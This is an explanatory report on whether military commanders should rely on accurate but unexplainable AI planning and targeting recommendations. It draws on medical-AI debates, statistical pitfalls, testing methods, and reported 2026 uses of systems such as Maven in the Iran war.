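# Accuracy versus explainability in accepting black-box military recommendations

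## The decision and the terms needed to discuss it

Armed forces use software to help commanders decide what to attack, where to move and what the enemy will probably do next. Much of the newer software relies on machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Those rules can consist of billions of numbers, which nobody can read as a line of reasoning. So a commander may know how often such a program has been right in tests but not why it ranks one plan above another.

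Suppose a colonel commands a brigade of perhaps 4,000 soldiers and has orders to cross a river before enemy reinforcements arrive. Her staff, the officers who plan for her, have prepared three candidate plans, which the military calls courses of action, and she has two hours to choose one. The brigade can cross in the north, over a damaged bridge that the engineers think they can repair overnight. It can cross in the south at a shallow ford, which is safer but would take a day longer. Or it can cross in the centre, along a narrow road under high ground where the staff expect enemy artillery, and past a village where some residents remain. The staff rank the north first, the south second and the centre last. The brigade also has a planning system, which ranks the centre first without an explanation. In 100 simulated battles, the plan the system ranked first achieved the mission 71 times, and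 the plan the staff ranked first achieved it 58 times.

The case is invented, numbers included.

### Advice and weapons

The colonel's planning system is a decision-support system, which is software that informs or advises the person who makes the decision. According to an opinion article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, such systems used in targeting merge intelligence from many sources, nominate and prioritise targets and, increasingly, run generative models (the kind that write text) over all of it. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select and engage targets without human intervention. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, adopts this definition, which the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense share.

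The difference between an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system does not depend on how sophisticated each one is. As Wood points out, the definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that armed forces have had for decades. An anti-radiation missile homes in on whatever is emitting radar signals, and a close-in weapon system fires at incoming missiles largely on the basis of speed and heading. Most such weapons contain little or no AI. A decision-support system, meanwhile, might use highly opaque software without ever firing a weapon.

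The difference is that a human decides between the output and the strike, but that decision can be very short. The War on the Rocks article estimates roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision, based on the thousand strikes that US forces reportedly made against Iran in one day. That average assumes the decisions were made one at a time; twenty teams working in parallel would have nearly half an hour per decision. Still, the worry is reasonable, because an officer who only has time to press "accept" is making the decision in name only. Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, reports the view of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of human-rights groups, that these systems leave only a "dangerously thin" line between recommending a strike and carrying it out.

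### What is in use in 2026

Most of the public evidence comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, which the US military calls Operation Epic Fury. Officials speaking on the record confirmed little at first. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for Central Command, the US headquarters running the campaign, told Manson that the command used a variety of AI tools to screen incoming data but that they did not make targeting decisions. He would not name the tools or the companies behind them. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, said in a video that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that he did not name any systems either.

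Manson's anonymous sources identified the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that draws on more than 150 data sources, and said it was running Claude, a large language model from Anthropic.

Official confirmation of Maven's part came in June, in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power a data centre belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated under oath that Maven had enabled US forces to send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and that xAI's model, Grok, was already in use within Maven. *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP report carried by Space War, adds that the government had acknowledged in March that Claude was still in use in the war after the government's break with Anthropic. Gungor (2026), in *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*, quotes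 Stanley more fully, crediting Maven's "frontier workflows" with the 2,000 targets and praising Grok for "greatly increased operational efficiency".

That confirms that Maven was used. The evidence about Grok is weaker, because the quoted words don't link the model to any particular strike, and Stanley was testifying to keep the turbines running, which gave him a strong reason to stress how much the military needs xAI.

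The officials' numbers also measure pace. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, gives the usual totals of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. None of these statements includes a figure for how often Maven's nominations were right or how often somebody rejected one. Accounts of AI's part in the bombing of a school at Minab on the first day still relied on press reports in late November. O'Connor (2026) noted then, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the Pentagon had not yet released its findings.

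Newer tools come closer to the colonel's situation. In June 2026 the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) that would continuously scan intelligence and turn it into options for commanders "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. It promises rigorous testing during development and fielding but reports no results. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, officials expect the agents to recommend courses of action as well. Taylor (2026), in *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says*, quotes Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza on a similar aim for the US Navy, a human-machine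 team that can "anticipate adversary actions and recommend optimal courses of action". Neither announcement concerns an army brigade, and both describe intentions more than results, so the colonel's case goes slightly beyond what has been publicly reported.

Outsiders have doubts about the agents. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* cites Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP, who argues on theoretical grounds that some tasks require more computation than a language model can perform, and that a model given such a task will make things up. His argument is about language models as a class, and he did not test Agent Network. A Pentagon intelligence-security official outside the programme told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is already a major challenge.

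### Terms that come apart

Explainability, predictability and reliability are separate properties, though people who argue about these systems often use the terms as if each implied the others. Much of the argument depends on which of these properties a commander needs.

A **black box** is a system whose users can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Often its makers cannot either. The colonel can see what went in (maps, unit strengths, intelligence reports) and what came out (the centre). Wood distinguishes two causes. Some programs have too many interlocking parts for anyone to work through, even if a person could in principle. Others, such as deep neural networks, are hard to follow because of the method itself. Secrecy can leave outsiders just as ignorant, and Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, expects military systems to stay highly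 classified, but someone may still understand a secret method. A black box can perform very well. For example, a neural network might correctly pick out tanks in aerial photographs 97 times in 100 without anyone being able to say how.

An **explanation** is an account of why the system gave a particular output. It may describe the mechanism, identify the inputs that weighed most, or give reasons in military terms, such as that the enemy's reserve cannot reach the centre before dawn. Explanations of black boxes are usually post hoc, meaning that a separate method, or the model itself, produces them after the output. Marijan describes one such method, the surrogate model. Engineers collect the black box's outputs over many cases and fit a simple model to them, such as a short decision tree (a branching series of questions) that a person can read. But the tree only approximates the black box,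 and Marijan cites scholars who call the result "ersatz understanding". For example, the tree and the colonel's system might both rank the centre first, the tree because the enemy reserve is far away and the system because of some pattern in the terrain data. The colonel would then have a clear but incorrect explanation of the system's output.

An **interpretable model** is simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation. One example is a scoring sheet that gives a plan of attack three points for outnumbering the defender three to one and two for a covered approach, and subtracts four for enemy artillery within range. An officer could add up the points and pick the plan with the highest total. An interpretable model can still be unreliable, as this one might be if whoever wrote it misjudged the artillery. Marijan uses "interpretability" more loosely, for operators' grasp of how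 a model functions and why it reaches certain decisions. The stricter sense has the advantage that one can test for it by trying to work through the calculation by hand.

**Predictability** is the degree to which a user can tell beforehand what a system will do. **Reliability** is the degree to which the system does its job correctly and consistently under stated conditions. Users can predict what Wood's older weapons will do without an explanation of how they work. For example, a pilot who cannot describe how an anti-radiation missile processes a signal still knows that it will home in on an operating radar. A system can also be predictable without being reliable. If a classifier labels every tracked vehicle a tank, users can foresee that it will mislabel a bulldozer.

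The colonel's system, by contrast, does well in simulation but is hard to predict. Her staff, who put the centre last, would not have guessed its output. Wood holds that predictability is the critical value for simple autonomous weapons, and that a soldier who knows when the weapon will and will not work can do without knowing why. He extends this to opaque AI by comparing it with animals in combat roles. But a planning system would hardly be worth having if the staff could always foresee its first choice. They might instead learn where its rankings tend to hold up, for example in open country more than around villages. Users can know this about a black box, and it is the kind of knowledge Wood's argument depends on.

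### Three kinds of recommendation

In this report, a recommendation is any output that a person may accept or reject. The evidence that would show it to be right depends on the kind of recommendation.

A **classification** is a judgment about what something is, for example that a vehicle is a tank. It is already right or wrong when the system produces it, and people can sometimes check it by inspecting the object, though in a war they may never get the chance. Testers call the known answer the ground truth, and they score a classifier by comparing its labels with the ground truth over many cases.

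A **forecast** is a claim about what will happen, such as that the enemy will attack in the north. Most forecasts can eventually be checked against events, but one event may not be enough. If the system put the chance of a northern attack at 70 percent, one quiet night in the north proves very little. Checking that figure requires many such forecasts, about seven in ten of which should come true. Commanders also act on forecasts, which can change what happens. If a colonel moves her guns north, and the enemy notices and attacks in the south, the forecast has failed even though it may have been a good one when it was made.

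A **prescription** recommends an action, such as attacking at the river in the centre. No later event can confirm it the way an attack in the north confirms a forecast of one. The centre is the right choice only if it would turn out better than the north or the south, and the brigade will cross only once. If the colonel takes the centre and wins, she might have won at the northern bridge with half the losses, and if she loses, the bridge might have been worse. The evidence therefore has to come from comparing plans over many cases, which is why her system's record comes from a simulator, where the same battle can be rerun under different plans.

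Somebody also has to decide what "better" means. The 71 against 58 counts missions achieved but leaves out soldiers lost and villagers killed, and a different count might reverse the ranking. The War on the Rocks article gives an example in which intelligence has correctly located an enemy commander and a strike would be lawful. He is also talking to a faction that is quietly exploring a ceasefire, and killing him would almost certainly end the talks. Even a flawless classification would not settle whether to strike.

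Actual outputs often mix these kinds. When a targeting system nominates a missile launcher and puts it near the top of the list, the nomination rests on a classification and the ranking is a prescription. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries currently use such systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more and faster strikes bring strategic success. O'Connor, citing Axios, writes that Cooper told Washington in July that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still striking at US forces in the region. Even if every item on that list had been classified correctly, that would not have shown that working through the list was the right plan.

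### Proof or reasons

Even within the US military, some are cautious about the pressure for speed. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining what to hit, but he wants humans to be confident that it will deliver violence only where they intend, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). His demand is about what the system does, so good enough testing could in principle meet it. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, takes a similar view. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, because without checking, nobody can say whether the tools make things better or worse.

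The War on the Rocks article argues for having reasons available after a strike. When reviewers examined a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, they reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed, and militaries improve their targeting by learning from such reviews. If no one can follow how a system nominated the target, reviewers have much less to reconstruct. The colonel wants reasons earlier, before she commits the brigade, but a success rate gives neither her nor the reviewers the reasons they need.

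One side holds that the colonel has good grounds to follow the recommendation if the system's recommendations have done better than the staff's under conditions like hers, whether or not anyone can explain how it produced this one. The philosopher Alex John London has made this argument for medicine. The other side holds that she needs reasons specific to this case. The record describes other battles, but she must judge this one and answer for it, and she cannot do that properly without knowing what about this river and this enemy favours the centre.

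## The argument from medicine for relying on tested accuracy

London, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, made his case for using black boxes in medicine in a 2019 essay. The argument has four steps:

1. Where experts understand the causes at work in their field, their explanations are a good reason to trust them.
2. In much of medicine, doctors do not understand the causes well, and explanations that seemed convincing have often been wrong.
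3. Where that is so, careful testing is a better guide than explanation to whether a method works.
4. Less accurate methods harm patients, so anyone who would give up accuracy for a simpler system has to show some benefit that makes up for the harm.

London concludes that a general rule requiring medical AI to be explainable is unfounded and could do harm. The argument depends heavily on the claim that medical experts have a poor understanding of causes, since explanations would offer real assurance in a field whose experts did understand them. A commander who wants to use the argument therefore has to ask how well anyone understands the causes of success in battle.

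### Experts who know the causes

London begins with an ideal that black boxes fail to meet, the ancient Greek *techne*, a productive skill that includes knowing why its methods work. His examples are building a house, making shoes for a horse and besieging a stronghold. Aristotle contrasted people who had such a skill with "empirics", who knew from experience what worked but could not say why. An empiric knows that chicken is good for patients, while a theorist may know that lean meat is healthy without knowing that chicken is lean. A physician with a techne knows both, and so can explain the prescription and choose a substitute when there is no chicken.

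The modern example is a structural engineer who knows the site, the materials and the stresses, can simulate a bridge under load to within a known margin of error, and can tell a town council which parts of the design are negotiable. London grants that such explanations not only reassure people but also let outsiders hold the expert to account for avoidable mistakes and see that she is not imposing arbitrary preferences on them. The computer scientist William Swartout argued in 1983 that a program that advises doctors should likewise be able to justify its advice by sound medical principles.

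Engineers train a deep neural network to detect diabetic eye disease by feeding it thousands of images of retinas, each labelled as diseased or healthy. Training adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs match the labels, and testers then try it on labelled images it has not seen. No one gives the network a theory of the disease. Knowing which inputs most affect a system's output may not help doctors much. One system for predicting which patients would return to hospital associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of readmission. The test result may be a useful predictor, but doctors can't use it to decide what to do for the patient.

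### What doctors do without knowing why

London replies that medicine seldom resembles bridge-building. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain. They rely on these drugs because patients who take them get better.

Relying on a plausible explanation has sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. By the time clinical trials showed that this was false, many women had undergone a more damaging operation than they needed. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, researchers gave beta-carotene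 and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying at a higher rate than those who were not. London adds that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though researchers generally had a theory of why each should work.

He also points out that doctors are black boxes to one another. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses is often relying on associations that nobody can inspect, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. London's earlier one-page article, *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, cites decades of work by psychologists such as Paul Meehl and Robyn Dawes, who argued that simple algorithms often beat clinicians at specific diagnostic and prediction tasks. This work is a good reason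 to test experts against machines, but a weaker reason to prefer black boxes, because the algorithms that did well were simple.

A less accurate test misses more disease and raises more false alarms, both of which harm patients. In his best-known phrase, London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" when there is no concrete assurance that other benefits offset those risks. People tend to quote "lethal prejudice" without the conditions. He allows for choosing a simpler model when there is evidence that patients gain from it.

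War seems to combine well-understood problems, like those in structural engineering, with poorly understood ones, like many in medicine. If the colonel needs to know whether the damaged northern bridge will carry a tank once it has been repaired, she should want the engineers' calculation, however good her planning system's record is. The same goes for fuel consumption and the range of enemy guns. How the enemy commander will react to a crossing in the centre, or whether tired troops will keep going under fire, is much closer to the question of why lithium works. Officers have theories about such things, and some have been as harmful as the theory behind radical mastectomy. Before 1914, French doctrine put great faith in the spirit of attacking infantry, and the French army fared very badly in the first weeks of the war. London's argument therefore applies to the colonel's system mainly where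 its rankings depend on matters that her staff do not understand well either.

### The pneumonia model

Critics of black boxes often cite a system for predicting which pneumonia patients will die. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network was more accurate than the alternatives, but that it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors knew this and usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their death rate, and the network learned that lower rate. A hospital that used its scores to decide who could safely go home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed care. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and correct it.

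London thinks the network correctly answered a different question, which was who would die given the care that patients normally receive. Asthmatics really were at lower risk under that care. The records could not show who would die without treatment, because every outcome depended partly on care that the records did not describe. If the records had included treatments, he says, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. The scores might still help a hospital find patients who do badly under standard care and need more care. He thinks it is important to work out which judgment the data can support, test the system on that judgment, and use it for nothing else.

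London's account of the case seems right, but it does not explain how a hospital would notice the mistake. Testing accuracy on past records would have missed it, because the asthmatics in those records did survive. Somebody had to look at what a model had learned about asthma, or else run a trial in which doctors acted on the scores, and patients might have died before the trial gave an answer. So a readable model can be useful even to someone who accepts London's account, because it lets people find out without such a trial that the accuracy test measured the wrong thing.

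A model trained on military records can make the same error. Suppose an army gives its heaviest escorts to convoys on its most dangerous road, and few of those convoys suffer losses. The model will rate the road as safe, which is accurate for escorted convoys. An officer who relies on that rating to send a convoy without its escort exposes it to the danger the escort was preventing.

### From prediction to intervention

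London concludes from such cases that associations that predict well may not show what will happen when somebody intervenes, and he warns against using them for that purpose unless somebody has tested the interventions too. This matters a great deal for the colonel, because a course of action is an intervention. She needs to know how her own brigade will do if she sends it to attack in the centre, which may differ from how brigades that attacked there have tended to do.

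Made-up figures show how different the two can be. An archive contains 200 river crossings, half against a weak enemy and half against a strong one. Commanders mostly chose the centre when the enemy was weak and the north when it was strong.

| Enemy | Succeeded in the centre | Succeeded in the north |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Strong | 6 of 20 (30%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |
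| All crossings | 78 of 100 (78%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |

A system that learned only from the bottom row would rank the centre first. Its prediction would be accurate, since 78 percent of the brigades that attacked there succeeded, but the north was the better choice against either enemy. If enemy strength was the only relevant difference between the crossings, about 140 of the 200 would have succeeded if every commander had gone north, and about 120 if all had gone through the centre.

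Statisticians write P(success | centre) for the chance of success among brigades that chose the centre, here 0.78, and P(success | do(centre)) for the chance of success if someone sends a brigade there regardless of the enemy's strength, here 0.60. For the north the two figures are 0.55 and 0.70, so the ranking reverses.

The problem barely arises for a classification, because whether a vehicle is a tank does not depend on what the colonel does next. It does arise for a recommended plan, where the proper comparison is with a drug trial. Researchers give a drug to randomly chosen patients, withhold it from others, and compare the results, so they can learn that it works without knowing how. A system that recommends plans has to pass a similar test, which compares the results of following its plans with the results of following others.

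The colonel's system has passed one version of this test, because its record comes from a simulator and so reflects the plans themselves rather than the circumstances in which commanders tended to choose them. Medicine's equivalents of a simulator are laboratory animals and cells in dishes. London notes that these do not reliably predict what a treatment will do in people, which is why treatments that look promising in animals go through human trials before doctors prescribe them.

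### The conditions London attaches

London compares the approved use of an AI system to a drug's indications, the conditions for which doctors may prescribe it. Regulators should limit each system to specific tasks on which testers have shown it to be accurate, and discourage other likely uses. Developers should check that their data suit the decision in question. They should also test the system on several data sets that reflect the variety of real hospitals, and look for the limits beyond which its performance breaks down.

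Before hospitals adopt the system, researchers should compare it with standard care in a prospective trial, which follows patients from the start of the study instead of relying on old records. The trial should measure results that matter to patients. Where people and machines perform the same task, it should measure how well each performs. After adoption, hospitals should keep auditing the system, because its accuracy can change as medical practice changes. In his earlier article, London also wanted the testing to be independent.

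Regulators have often asked for much less. Babic, Gerke and colleagues noted in *Science* in 2021 that most AI-based medical devices in the United States had reached the market by a route that requires substantial equivalence to an existing device but usually no clinical trial. London's comparison with aspirin does not support relying on such a device, because people can do without knowing the mechanism only when they have good evidence of the effect.

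### Reliability as a ground for belief

Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, defends a theory of knowledge he calls computational reliabilism, which supports London's position. It derives from process reliabilism, a view associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. *Grounds for trust* (2019) gives the example of Peter, who is justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4 without needing a theory of arithmetic, because counting small numbers is usually a reliable process.

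*Grounds for trust* applies this idea to computer simulations. Researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results when it yields trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for that comes from checks of the program against its specification and against the world, tests of whether the results survive small changes in the assumptions, the history of similar programs, and expert knowledge. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning. He calls it externalist because the justification comes from the algorithm's reliability, not from anything a user learns by looking inside it.

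Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue for relying on tested accuracy in medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They doubt that transparency alone could establish trustworthiness. According to *Transparent AI* (2021), a commentary on their article, they think that even an interpretable predictor, a readable model that engineers use to make sense of an opaque one, cannot fully overcome the opacity.

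On this view, the colonel could be justified in believing that the centre is the best plan without knowing why the system ranked it first. But a process's reliability depends on which cases it is judged on. Suppose that 70 of her system's 100 test battles took place in open country, where its plans succeeded 60 times, and 30 took place near villages, where they succeeded 11 times. The staff's plans succeeded 40 times in open country and 18 times near villages. The totals are still 71 and 58, yet near villages the staff do much better than the system, and the central route runs past a village. Reliabilism provides no rule for choosing the right set of cases, which philosophers call the generality problem. Somebody has to choose, and choosing well takes some knowledge of warfare.

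Another difficulty, which Durán and Jongsma accept, is that trust of this kind does not on its own justify an action. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of their arguments compelling but think the gap between justified belief and justified action is still a reason for fear. A doctor may be right to believe that surgery offers the longest life, while the patient would prefer a shorter life without it. Similarly, the colonel may be right to believe that the centre offers the best chance of crossing and still have to decide whether that chance is worth the danger to the villagers.

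### From accuracy to better outcomes

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, argue that an accurate system does not necessarily benefit patients. A diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it properly, and people respond differently to software than to their own judgment. Users sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even after watching it perform well, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. It is most common among experts in the field, people who have seen the system make a mistake, and users who find the system opaque. A brigade staff with a new planning tool could easily fit all three descriptions.

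The effect can be large enough that a less accurate model leads to better decisions. For example, a black box might be right 90 percent of the time, a readable model 85 percent, and unaided staff 70 percent. If the staff follow the black box in a random half of cases and their own judgment in the rest, they are right 80 percent of the time. If they instead follow the readable model in a random 90 percent of cases, they are right 83.5 percent of the time. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a preference for accurate black boxes may itself be a lethal prejudice. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate.

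Users sometimes care about other things more than accuracy. In a study they describe, some pathologists saw an AI system as a way to draw their attention to suspicious areas of an image, which they would examine anyway. One said that for this purpose it "doesn't have to be very accurate". An intelligence analyst who inspects every vehicle the software flags might feel the same, as long as there are few enough flags to inspect them all.

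London can accept much of this. His conditions include trials that measure what happens to patients, and a system that doctors ignored would show no benefit in such a trial. Both sides reject blanket rules, so they are closer than the shared insult suggests. They differ mainly over who must produce the evidence. London expects it from anyone who would give up accuracy, while Hatherley and colleagues expect it from anyone who claims that accuracy will help.

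The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden is an example of such evidence. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest. The system also marked suspicious areas, which showed the radiologists where to look but not why the score was high.

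Radiologists using the AI system found 338 cancers among 53,043 women (6.4 per 1,000), compared with 262 among 52,872 (5.0 per 1,000) under the standard procedure. False alarms hardly changed, and the number of readings fell by 44 percent. Finding more cancers does not by itself show a health benefit, because some might never have caused trouble, so the researchers also counted cancers that came to light between screenings. They reported in 2026 that there were 82 of these with AI and 93 without. Chance could explain the difference, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that the new procedure was no worse.

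MASAI answers the objection well for this system, because it measured radiologists and software working together. But the trial required more than 100,000 women and years of follow-up, and no army can randomly assign river crossings on anything like that scale.

### Is a black box like a drug?

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications from the wider debate in medicine and found no consensus and no trend over time. Other authors in the debate repeatedly referred to two writers, London and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Floridi wants explainability added to the established principles of medical ethics.

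Several of the publications deny that a black box resembles a drug. Researchers often assume that a drug will have similar effects outside the trial, but machine-learning systems can fail when they are moved to a different hospital. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, then could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Another objection is that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows the reasons for the decision to prescribe it. She may decide against it if her patient is much older than anyone in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can make the same kind of check with a black box by comparing the patient with the people in its training data, as long as its developers are open about how they built and tested it.

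That reply works for the patient's age, which everybody records, but less well for the lighting, which doctors would compare only if they already suspected it mattered. Similarly, a commander can check whether the testers included river crossings, but the system may fail because of a difference that nobody thought to record.

Blackman and Veerapen also argue mathematically that requiring explainability can lower the best achievable accuracy but never raise it. Explainable algorithms are a subset of all the algorithms that could do a task, and the best member of a subset cannot be better than the best member of the whole set. This is true but of little use to a buyer. The best explainable algorithm may be as accurate as the best algorithm overall, and nobody chooses from the set of all possible algorithms. The colonel has one system, and she cannot learn from the theorem whether someone could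 have built an explainable one that did as well. Blackman and Veerapen more or less concede this when they allow that a particular explainable algorithm may outperform a particular black box.

### Explanations after the fact

One compromise is to keep the accurate black box and add an explanation, but Babic and colleagues argue against requiring this. Their main objection, which Marijan takes up in the military debate, is that surrogate models give users only "ersatz understanding". Tiny changes in an image can also produce quite different explanations, and users may combine an explanation with their existing beliefs into a story that makes them overconfident. Babic and colleagues say regulators should ask how a device performs in the hands of its intended users.

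IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, shows the danger of relying on explanations. Santa Clara University's *Beyond explainability* describes a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Watson recommended a drug for cancers that had spread there, and cited a study showing that the drug worked. This mistake was obvious, but a similar citation could make a less obvious one look well founded. The citation also gave doctors something they could check, unlike a recommendation alone.

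Joshua Hatherley later returned to the subject with different colleagues and defended these explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) accepts that they only approximate what the black box does but argues that they can still be useful. It cites an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists used AI to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Radiologists who also saw a map of the areas that had most influenced the system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its output. They were better at following the system when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong. The article adds that people's explanations of their own judgments often fail to match how they reached them, and that doctors rely on one another anyway.

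That is a benefit, though it may depend on the task. A radiologist can judge for herself whether the highlighted patch contains a lesion. If the colonel's system highlighted the distance to the enemy's reserve, her staff could check the distance but could not tell from it whether the centre was the best plan. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring also report studies in which explanations made people more inclined to accept automated output without checking it, or worsened the combined performance of people and machine. So whether an explanation helps also needs to be tested with the people who will use it.

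Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, find limits both in explaining every individual decision and in relying on accuracy alone. They propose "institutional explanations", which cover who designed the system, what the designers did to avoid bias and how they worked with its future users. Similarly, Babic and colleagues note that many doctors know little about the trial behind a prescription drug but know that the US Food and Drug Administration approved it and that other experts keep examining it. The colonel cannot run her own tests in two hours, so she too depends on whoever did the testing.

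Babic and colleagues make one exception that bears on the colonel's case. If an AI system decides which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines, the patients who lose out have a claim to know the rules, so they would use an interpretable model from the start, even if it were somewhat less accurate. *“Just” accuracy?* likewise holds that fair procedure requires explainability when AI allocates scarce medical care. A plan of attack also distributes harm, among the colonel's own units and between her soldiers and the villagers. London's argument is strongest when everyone affected wants the same thing from the system, as a patient and a doctor both want the right diagnosis, but the villagers want something different from a successful crossing.

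### Questions to put to a military system

London's conditions, with the additions that his critics have earned, translate into questions that a commander or her superiors could ask before relying on a black box:

1. What task did the testers measure, and is it the decision at hand? A system with a good record of identifying vehicles has no record of choosing which ones to strike.
2. If the system recommends actions, did anyone compare the results of following its advice with the results of other plans, or did they only score its predictions?
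3. What terrain, forces and opponents did the tests include, and where did performance break down?
4. What was the rival method? The nearest thing to standard care is a competent staff with the same information and the same amount of time.
5. Did officers like the intended users take part, under realistic time pressure, and did they decide better with the system than without it?
6. What counted as success, and did the count include the brigade's own losses and harm to civilians?
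7. Who ran the tests, and did they stand to gain from a good result?
8. Who is checking the results now, and do they have the authority to withdraw the system?

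## Showing that the machine's recommendations are better

Testers can often check whether a machine identified a vehicle or forecast an attack correctly. There is no known correct answer for the best way to cross a river, so people who test planning systems rely on simulators, exercises and the opinions of experienced officers.

### Vehicles and attacks

Tests of a classifier usually start with labelled images. Analysts mark each vehicle in several thousand aerial photographs as a tank or something else, and keep some of the photographs out of the system's training. The system's score is the share of these withheld photographs on which it agrees with the analysts. If the analysts mistook an inflatable decoy for a tank, a system that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. An army can avoid this by photographing vehicles it has parked on its own training range, but the enemy's vehicles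 will be camouflaged and in other places.

Combat also shows whether some recommendations were correct. After a strike, someone may study the video or inspect the wreck and find that the target was a lorry. But nobody inspects the vehicles that the system dismissed, so most of the launchers it missed go unrecorded.

A correct accuracy figure can mislead when targets are rarer in the field than in the test. A classifier might recognise 97 percent of missile launchers and wrongly flag 3 percent of other vehicles. If half the vehicles in the test are launchers, 97 percent of the vehicles it flags will be launchers. On a road network with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, it will flag 97 launchers and 297 other vehicles, so about three quarters of its flags will be wrong. A commander who has to approve strikes needs to know what share of flags are right in real traffic.

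Testers judge forecasts by comparing them with what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the system gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose attacks come on 30 of 100 nights. A system that gives a 30 percent chance every night scores 0.21. Another system gives 60 percent on 40 of the nights, 24 of which bring attacks, and 10 percent on the other 60, six of which do. It scores 0.15. Attacks happen as often as each system's forecasts imply, but only the second system helps an officer decide when to double the guard.

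Commanders change what happens when they act on forecasts, so testers may have to withhold the forecasts from them for a trial period, though withholding a warning that turned out to be right would be hard to defend. The most important events are also rare. A war may include nightly shelling but only two or three major offensives, so most of a system's record will come from less important forecasts.

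### Plans in a simulator

A simulator can rerun a battle under every plan, but it scores the plans by its own rules, and somebody had to write them.

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes an early planning prototype from the US Military Academy at West Point. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives points for the results and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. Two squads of about ten soldiers fight in a simulated village. The program gains 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and 0.45 for each enemy death. It loses 5 points for losing the whole friendly squad and 0.50 for each friendly death, but none for harm to villagers. Ignoring tiny amounts for movement, a plan that kills ten enemies and loses nine friendly soldiers scores 5 + 4.5 − 4.5 = 5, while a plan that avoids contact scores 0. Whether nine deaths are acceptable depends on the mission,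 but Corbett's choice of points settles this in advance.

Corbett acknowledges that the prototype leaves out vehicles, aircraft, artillery, drones and scouting. Such an omission could reverse the colonel's ranking. If her simulator left out the artillery that her staff expect above the central road, that road might look like the best way to the river, and simulating 10,000 battles instead of 100 would not correct the error.

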